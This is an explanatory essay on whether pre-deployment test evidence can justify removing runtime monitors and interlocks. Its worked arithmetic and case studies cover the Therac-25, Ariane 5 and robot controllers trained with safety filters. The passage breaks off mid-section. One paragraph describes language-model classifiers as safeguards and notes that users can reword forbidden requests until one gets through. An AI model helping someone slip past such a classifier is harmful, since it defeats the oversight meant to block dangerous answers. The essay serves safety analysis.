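# When training-time evidence justifies removing a deployment safeguard

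## What a runtime monitor does and what is lost when it is removed

A deployment safeguard is anything outside a system that can stop, correct or replace the system's output while people are using it, such as a circuit that cuts the power, software that overrides an autopilot, or a driver with a foot near the brake. Engineers put safeguards around components they cannot fully check. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error instead of written rules, are among the hardest to check. But safeguards cost money, slow things down and block harmless actions, so the operator of a system that works well eventually asks whether the safeguard is still needed and whether evidence gathered before deployment justifies removing it.

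In a lift, a controller decides when the doors close, and a sensor in the doorway reopens them if it detects an obstruction. Suppose a manufacturer trains a new controller on camera footage to close the doors only when passengers are clear, and the doors never touch anyone in 10,000 test closings. The sensor now seems to do little except reopen the doors unnecessarily. Whether the manufacturer can leave it out depends on how often the controller would still close the doors when someone is in the way, how many of those mistakes the sensor would catch, and how much 10,000 safe closings can establish about either.

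### The monitor and its fallback

The door sensor is part of a runtime monitor, an automatic safeguard that checks a system's behaviour while it operates and intervenes when a limit is about to be broken. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha originated. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a programmer who has a slow sorting method with a proof of correctness and a fast, complicated one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, through an interface that lets it reorder the items but never add, delete or change one. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the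 sorting.

Physical systems are harder to monitor because often nobody can say whether a steering command was right. The monitor therefore tests whether the fallback could still recover after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747 and used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

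Aviation engineers call the descendant of this design run-time assurance, and an ASTM standard describes a version for unmanned aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) breaks it into steps that repeat throughout a flight. The primary controller reads the state of the aircraft and issues a command. The monitor checks whether that command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. If so, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over until a release condition is met. A safety filter intervenes less, replacing the unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

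A runtime monitor must intervene before failure becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A car travelling at speed v, with brakes that slow it at rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is safe only while its distance d from the wall satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a monitor that starts braking less than 25 metres from the wall cannot prevent the crash. The monitor therefore depends on a correct figure for the brakes and a working measurement of the distance.

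A runtime monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a main advantage, because engineers need not repeat the safety verification each time they change the controller. In the original design, engineers must trust the monitor, the switch and the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which checks during operation replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe. If the monitor is removed, the safety evidence has to come from tests of the controller itself, and a retrained controller needs new tests.

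### People and classifiers as monitors

The unverified controller in this scheme can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a run-time assurance system fitted to the fleet less than two years before, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system has saved 13 pilots.

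More often the person is the safeguard. Hobbs and Li distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can step in. Approval works only where decisions come slowly enough for someone to think about them. Watching suits faster systems, but it depends on the person paying attention. A person can notice trouble that nobody thought to specify, which a fixed monitor cannot do. But a person's miss rate varies. Hobbs and Li report that people tend to start by assuming automation is perfect, and that overtrust leads them to rely on it where it is ill-suited. A supervisor who catches 99 of every 100 errors from a controller that errs often may catch a much smaller share from one that errs twice a year.

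AI labs use classifiers in the same role. These are smaller models that read the requests sent to a language model, or the answers it produces, and block or reroute the dangerous ones. The fallback is a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. Unlike in run-time assurance, no formula like v² ≤ 2ad defines which answers are dangerous, so the classifier is itself a learned component, and somebody has to measure its error rate. A user who wants a forbidden answer can reword the request until it gets through, so a miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often that user will succeed.

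### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a controller errs on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), and the monitor misses 1 error in 100. If the two fail independently, the risk of an uncaught error is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 demands. Removing the monitor raises that risk to 1 in 1,000, an increase by a factor of 100. This factor depends only on the monitor's miss rate. A better controller lowers the risk both with and without the monitor, but removing the monitor still multiplies it by 100.

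Now suppose that half of the controller's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor. Fog, say, hides the obstacle from a camera that both of them use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Write p for the controller's error rate, m for the monitor's miss rate on the other errors, and c for the share of errors with a common cause. The risk with the monitor in place is then

p × [c + (1 − c) × m].

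With c at one half this comes to about 1 in 2,000, and removing the monitor only doubles it.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Bad outcomes per million demands, monitor on | Factor by which removal multiplies the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 109 | 9 |
| 50% | 505 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 |

In the lower rows, removing the monitor adds little risk because it was providing little protection, and the system was already fifty times as dangerous as the independent calculation predicted. That doesn't justify removal, since a developer who finds such a result has reason to build a different monitor before removing the existing one. The 1% row is in some ways more worrying, because a common cause behind one error in a hundred halves the monitor's value and tests would hardly show it. In a test of 100,000 demands, the controller makes about 100 errors. The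 monitor misses one of them if failures are independent and two if they are not, a difference too small to detect in a single run.

A safeguard can also do harm by blocking a harmless action, which is called a false positive. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) add this harm to the harm the safeguard fails to prevent, calculating each as a rate multiplied by a severity. If the monitor in the example also blocks 1 harmless demand in 50, then in every 1,000 demands it prevents about one bad outcome and raises about twenty false alarms. It is worth keeping unless one bad outcome does less harm than twenty false alarms. That is an easy decision for lift doors, but it can be harder for aircraft. In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that an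 electronic data bus had failed, and triggered a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast in a series of stalls, and the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably the wrong design for the job.

False alarms also lead people to switch safeguards off. During the development of the F-16's collision-avoidance system, one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably disable it after a single unnecessary pull-up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the engineers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

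### Removing, narrowing and exempting

An operator who finds the false alarms too disruptive can narrow the safeguard or exempt some users instead of removing it. People often confuse these options in public debate. Removing a safeguard takes it away for every user and every use. Narrowing it leaves it running but makes it cover fewer situations or step in later. Exempting someone leaves the safeguard as it is but lets that person bypass it. In the lift, the manufacturer might leave out the sensor, set it to ignore anything smaller than a hand, or give the maintenance engineer an override key.

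These acts call for different evidence. Narrowing requires evidence about the controller's performance on the demands that will no longer be monitored. If the operator in the worked example withdraws the monitor from 5% of demands, and errors are spread evenly, total risk rises about sixfold, from 10 bad outcomes per million to nearly 60. If the controller is ten times more reliable on that 5%, total risk rises by only about half. Exemption depends mostly on evidence about who holds the key, what they need it for and whether anyone else can get hold of it, which a trial of the controller's performance does not provide.

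### Why separate things fail together

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent, and experiments on software have cast doubt on that assumption. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program for authorising a missile launch without communicating with each other, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

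Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They took 48 programs that had passed a screening test, written in three programming languages by agents from five systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the language or the vendor did not eliminate the shared failures. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-written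 code measure correctness, variety and quality, none of which shows whether two programs fail on the same inputs.

Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote the programs never met. This is a concern when a controller and a monitor are trained on the same data, because whatever is rare in that data is likely to be hard for both.

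Layers can also fail together because of how they are connected. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A fault in the active fuel-control computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. If so, they narrowed the safeguard by making it depend on the state of the system it was meant to monitor.

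### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show how to avoid part of the problem for monitors simple enough to have no faults. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of errors, so its target was to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. Because that claim could be wrong, Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect" and assign a probability that it is imperfect.

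Let pA be the chance that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the chance that the simple channel, B, contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The system fails only if A fails and B has a fault, so even if a faulty B fails every time A does, the risk is at most the probability that both are true. Whether B has a fault is the same on every demand, so knowing it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. The probabilities therefore multiply, and the risk is at most pA × pB.

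This step is not valid for two channels with measured failure rates. The risk that both fail is then the product of the rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B. The value of this covariance is almost never known. No demand is hard for a perfect channel, so a perfect channel, even one that is only possibly perfect, is easier to reason about than one with a good track record.

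With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000, as in the worked example. But the 1 in 100 is now the probability an assessor gives to the monitor having any fault at all, rather than the share of errors that slip past it. If that probability is well judged, 99 in 100 such monitors let nothing through and the remaining one may be worthless. The bound is an average over monitors that might have been built, but a plant's owner has only one of them.

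In this argument too, both channels may fail from a common cause, such as a shared sensor or a shared misunderstanding of what counts as danger. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such cases and propose 1 in 100,000 for it, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common causes. The total comes to about 2 in 100,000, so removing B would multiply the bound on the risk by 50. Improving the channels can't bring the total below C. If pA and pB are each cut to 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in 100 million, but the total is still about 1 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later extended the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

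The argument favours keeping a simple monitor over trusting a complicated controller, because proof and close inspection can support a claim about the monitor that no amount of testing can support for the controller. The argument does not apply to a language-model classifier, because nobody could call one possibly perfect.

### What failure-free tests can support

Training-time evidence about a controller is everything gathered before deployment: training records, data, simulations, tests and proofs about the trained model. In-service evidence comes from operation with real users, so it reflects what they actually do rather than what testers guessed they would do. But a clean record compiled with the safeguard switched on is the record of the controller and safeguard together. To learn about the controller alone, the operator has to log every intervention and work out which ones averted harm.

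A run without failures gives a statistical upper bound on how often a system fails. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so n trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that p is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the tester would recognise a failure.

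The lift's 10,000 clean closings therefore support a bound of 3 in 10,000. In a building where the doors close 1,000 times a day, they could still strike a passenger every three or four days. In the worked example, supporting the two-layer figure of 1 in 100,000 without the monitor would take 300,000 consecutive error-free demands. With the monitor, 3,000 error-free demands on the controller and 300 errors caught by the monitor, with none missed, would support the same figure if the two layers fail independently. The confidence would be about 90%, because the chances of each layer's bound being wrong add up. The tester can plant the 300 errors instead of waiting for them, if planted errors are enough like real ones.

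Under civil aviation's far harder target, a failure that could destroy an aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain the number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each condition can occur only about once in a billion hours if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet. By the rule of three, showing this through testing requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

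Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered ways around this calculation and found that none worked. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testers can also fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but when Butler and Finelli did this for six real programs, they found that reaching the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Fast testing helps only systems that act rarely. A system that takes one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second, but a flight controller already takes at least ten inputs a second in use, so testing at that rate would save no time.

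Splitting the job between redundant programs brings back the problem of common causes, which can make them fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The tester would then conclude that the programs fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but says elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

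Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by asking how confident an assessor should be. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To expect even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must either observe a billion or start out nearly convinced that the program is that reliable, and that initial confidence needs its own justification.

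Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence that a program will be reliable. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the same reasoning from ignorance gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, far above one in a billion. Combining several kinds of evidence does better than relying on any one of them, but not dramatically. Any argument from earlier products also assumes that the new one is similar. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system was similar to building a fly-by-wire one, and if so how similar, but they knew of no measure that could settle the question.

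## Two safeguards dropped on past evidence: Therac-25 and Ariane 5

The makers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from earlier models that had worked well. The Therac-25 lacked hardware protection that its predecessor had, and Ariane 5 kept a gap in its software's protection that had done no harm on Ariane 4. Programmers wrote every instruction in both systems, so the accidents that followed cannot be blamed on the opacity of trained models, and the mistakes in reasoning are easier to see.

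### From interlocks to software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a flattener absorbed much of the beam before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened or spread the beam.

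The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and both kept the hardware interlocks that physically stop the beam when something is out of place. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL decided not to duplicate all the interlocks on the Therac-25 and relied more on software instead. A single programmer developed that software from the Therac-6 program, and it also included routines from the Therac-20. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification before sale, a procedure available when a maker can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

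In March 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The company left out software errors, saying that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced them. It assumed that only faulty parts or random disturbances could make the computer go wrong. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for it. If that means per treatment, about 300 billion failure-free treatments would be needed to support the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure supports only an upper bound of one failure per 900 hours.

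Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a specific software flaw, because anyone who knew enough to do so could fix the flaw. Littlewood and Rushby instead assign a probability to the claim that a very simple channel has no flaws. Nobody could have made that claim about the Therac-25's program, which ran several tasks at once and let them change the same data without proper coordination.

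### The overdose in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, a planned dose of 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 in two years without a serious accident. The operator, who had become a fast typist, entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" for electron, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, so she started the treatment.

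The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units delivered out of 202 requested. The clinic had no document explaining the message. Minor stops were routine (another clinic had about 40 on some days), and the operator had only known them to be an inconvenience, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video link was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not tell that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam fired again. The dose reading was low because the overdose had saturated the sensors. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the accident.

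The fault depended on timing. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it checked for changes to the prescription only at the start of that period. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Nothing checked that the two matched. A slow typist would never have triggered the fault, so the risk grew as operators gained experience, and the clinic's first 500 patients were poor evidence of the risk to later ones.

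AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

Hospitals had installed eleven Therac-25s, and Leveson and Turner count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died as a result, including one who already had terminal cancer. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault, in the software check meant to confirm the turntable's position. The program skipped this check whenever a counter was at zero. Each run of a setup routine added one to the counter, but it could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th run. The operator apparently pressed the "set" button at that moment. A hardware interlock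 would not have shared this fault, because it would not have been part of the program.

### What the Therac-20's record measured

The Therac-20 had the same editing fault that killed patients on the Therac-25 in Tyler. After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation centre, looked for the fault on the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching. Whenever a new class began, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger found that students edited the settings in unusual ways and that certain sequences set off the fault. Each time, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

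As in the two-layer example, patients are harmed at a rate of p × m, where p is the software's rate of dangerous errors and m is the share of those errors that the interlock misses. By the rule of three, n treatments without injury therefore limit p only to about 3/(n × m). With 10,000 injury-free treatments and an interlock that misses 1 error in 100, the software could still be making a dangerous error in 3 of every 100 treatments. If the interlock misses nothing, the record will be clean whatever the value of p, so it gives no information about the software.

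A good record earned behind a safeguard is therefore evidence about the system and the safeguard as a pair. The error is to treat it as evidence about the system alone. It is an especially tempting error when the safeguard is excellent, because an excellent safeguard produces a clean record even with bad software behind it. (A learned controller can depend on its safeguard more deeply still, if the safeguard was active while it trained.)

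*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's "safety gain" as the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without the monitor, across the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system is approved to work). Nobody can calculate that difference from the monitored system's accident record alone.

It is unclear how much AECL relied on the Therac-20 in particular. Its fault-tree report mentioned field testing only in general terms, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. But the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and Leveson concludes in *Medical Devices* that the company assumed it was safe because it was reliable.

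Engineers still make formal "proven in use" arguments from past service. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European rail standard that recommends, for its two highest safety levels, a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, including safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. A component could accumulate those hours while an interlock caught its errors.

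### Finding the fault before removing the interlocks

AECL could have looked for the editing fault on the Therac-20, where the protective circuits were already detecting the errors, by treating every blown fuse as a software failure until someone had explained it. It could also have run the new machine with no patient in the room, had practised operators enter and correct prescriptions at full speed, and measured the beam with an instrument that could not saturate. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, did much the same after the second accident. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. He first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his instrument had saturated too.

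Ed Miller of the FDA doubted that testing would find every error of this kind, since each depended on an operator acting within a very narrow time window, and the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without accident. Automated analysis can search such sequences of operator actions systematically. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) applies it to a small model of the Therac-25 and its operator. The model stayed safe when the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly but not when the operator selected the mode again. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which behaviour had caused the accidents, and the analysis can find faults only in steps that the model includes.

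AECL eventually restored independent protection, including a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. In November 1985, before the deaths in Tyler, Canadian regulators had asked for an independent check on the turntable. After the FDA reviewed the modified machine, Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the dangerous software errors were gone. Its confidence rested on the added safety features, which would prevent a catastrophe if another error appeared.

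### The unprotected number on Ariane 5

On Ariane 5 no interlock had been hiding a fault. The software really had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently.

Ariane 5 tracked its motion with two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Their software was nearly the same as on Ariane 4. It converted certain values from 64-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value causes an error unless the code handles it. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers found seven variables at risk of such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within the 80% maximum they had set.

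The engineers picked those three because they thought physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. One of the three was the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. An analysis of Ariane 4's flights would have supported it, because the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight.

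Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the horizontal bias became too large to convert. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. Having a second unit gave no protection against this common-cause failure because both ran identical software. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned sharply, broke up and exploded.

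The mistake was to apply an analysis outside the conditions in which it was valid. A margin that is ample on one trajectory may not exist on another, so someone has to check the quantities it depends on before relying on it again. Here that quantity was horizontal speed in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5's designers could predict it, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial units.

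### The case for the omission

The engineers had reasons for leaving some operations unprotected. They examined every operation that could cause an error, and partners at several contractual levels agreed on which ones to protect. Each extra check uses processor time, and a flight computer with none to spare can fail in other ways. Hobbs and colleagues similarly note that run-time assurance can add cost and complexity, and can introduce more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. Keeping working software unchanged also avoids the faults that changes can introduce.

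Adding protection can also make a system less safe. Ariane 5's two inertial reference units shut down because their specification required it after any software error. That rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since the standby unit would take over. But both units had the same design error, so the rule switched off two computers with working hardware. The Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead.

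This defence is stronger for Ariane 4 than for Ariane 5. The failed conversion belonged to a function that aligned the units before launch and had no use once the rocket was moving. On earlier Arianes, the function kept running into the flight so that the crew could restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5's different launch sequence made this feature unnecessary, but its designers kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets. Switching it off at lift-off would have removed the danger and reduced the processor's workload.

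### The flight they could have simulated

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure. Engineers could have mounted an inertial unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals based on the predicted Ariane 5 trajectory. The supplier tested the units rigorously against environmental conditions but never against the new trajectory, because the specification did not include it.

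Simulations of the complete flight offered another chance to find the fault. The project planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. The engineers considered the units already qualified and doubted that the test signals could be precise enough. The real units also could not simulate their own breakdowns. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought precision mattered less than testing the whole system together. When investigators later ran the real software with the trajectory from the failed flight, the software failed in the same way.

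Past evidence can still count for something in new conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it an assessor can keep when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident in advance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in either season. Under the most pessimistic view consistent with those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

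The car stays the same in this calculation, so it would not cover the loss of an interlock. The calculation also requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. Comparing Ariane 5's trajectory with Ariane 4's would have shown that they were worse, because the unprotected variable depended on horizontal speed, which the new rocket gained five times as fast.

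## Robots trained with a safety filter and then run without it

The Therac-20's interlocks hid errors that its software kept making. Some robotics researchers deliberately create a similar arrangement. They train a robot in simulation while a safety filter corrects its unsafe actions, hoping it will learn to act safely by itself, and then run it without the filter. Because they can repeat a simulation thousands of times, they can measure how often the same controller fails with and without the filter.

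### How the filter corrects an action

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a formula that assigns a number, h, to every state of the robot. h is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For a robot walking near a pillar, h can be the width of the gap between them. For a car that is safe when v² ≤ 2ad, h can be 2ad − v².

The filter limits how fast h may fall by requiring its rate of change to be at least −αh, where α is a positive constant the engineer chooses. When the gap is wide, the robot may approach the pillar quickly. As the gap narrows, the permitted speed falls in proportion, and at zero the robot may not approach at all. A robot that always approaches at the maximum permitted speed keeps halving the gap but never closes it.

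Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a pillar straight ahead and α is 2 per second. It may approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second, but its controller asks for 1.5 metres per second forwards and 0.8 sideways. The filter has to find the nearest velocity that meets the condition. Write v for the requested velocity and a for the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Then h changes at the rate a·v, and the request is acceptable if a·v ≥ −αh. If it is not, the filter adds the correction

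(−αh − a·v) × a / |a|².

The vector a points directly away from the pillar and has length 1, so a·v is −1.5 and −αh is −1. The request falls short by 0.5, so the filter adds 0.5 metres per second backwards. The robot then moves forwards at 1 metre per second and still sideways at 0.8. With a gap of 0.1 metres, the filter would have allowed only 0.2 metres per second forwards.

### CBF-RL with and without its filter

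In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined this filter with reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and adjusts itself to increase the numerical reward it receives. During training, the filter corrected unsafe actions before the simulated robot carried them out, and a penalty cut the reward whenever the filter stepped in. To separate the effects of the correction and the penalty, they trained four versions of a controller that steers a robot past obstacles to a goal on a flat field, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts.

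| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two filter-trained controllers perform almost identically while the filter runs. Without it, one still reaches the goal nine times in ten, but the other, the filter-only controller, fails more than half the time and does worse than the controller that had no safety training. Judging the controllers by their filtered results would not have revealed this difference.

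Removing the filter also makes the better controller fail about seven times as often, raising its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The filter-only controller fails about fifty times as often without the filter. A robot that fails on 7.3% of trips is safe only where a collision does little harm, though Yang and colleagues conclude that their method makes it safe to deploy a robot without a runtime filter.

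The penalty seems to account for most of the performance that remains after the filter is removed. The controller trained with only the penalty succeeded 91.9% of the time without ever using the filter, and its 0.8-point difference from the controller trained with both is within the range of chance for 1,000 tests. Training with the filter helped more clearly when random disturbances pushed the robot off its commanded path. In those tests, the controller trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6% for penalty-only training. These figures don't include the spread across repeated training runs, and training the same controller again can give a very different result.

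Yang and colleagues also tested controllers trained in simulation on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when following its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs indoors and outdoors. On steps 0.3 metres high, the robot caught its feet on the risers and stumbled when its controller had been trained without either safety measure, but it climbed up and down with the controller trained with both.

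The reported trials are a handful of demonstrations, with no count of attempts or failures. By the rule of three, even 20 clean runs would support only the claim that the robot fails less than about 15% of the time, and showing a failure rate below 1% would take 300 clean runs. The stair trial also compares two training methods, whereas the decision to remove a filter depends on comparing the same controller with and without the filter. Yang and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation.

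Their theorem does not fill this gap. The barrier condition assumes that time flows continuously, whereas a simulator advances in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that if a controller obeys the condition, and the robot moves exactly as commanded, then after k steps of length Δt the value of h is at least

(1 − αΔt)ᵏ × h₀ − error,

where h₀ is the starting value and the error becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. With α at 2 per second and steps of 0.005 seconds, h can lose about 1% per step. This justifies using the filter in the simulator. But the proof starts from a controller that obeys the condition, and during training the filter is what makes that true. No proof shows that the network obeys it alone, so the evidence for the network is the 92.7%.

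### The 880 controllers

Three years earlier, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether controllers trained with a monitor come to depend on it. When they reran earlier studies of safe learning from the original code, they found comparisons that made the problem easier for the favoured method. Correcting for this removed almost all of the claimed improvement. Many studies also reported only one training run.

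Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, using 88 set-ups with 10 random seeds each. A seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting values. The set-ups varied the task, the learning algorithm, the type of monitor and how training treated the monitor's interventions. They ran each controller 100 times, with the monitor on and with it off, and called a controller dependent if its performance dropped significantly without the monitor.

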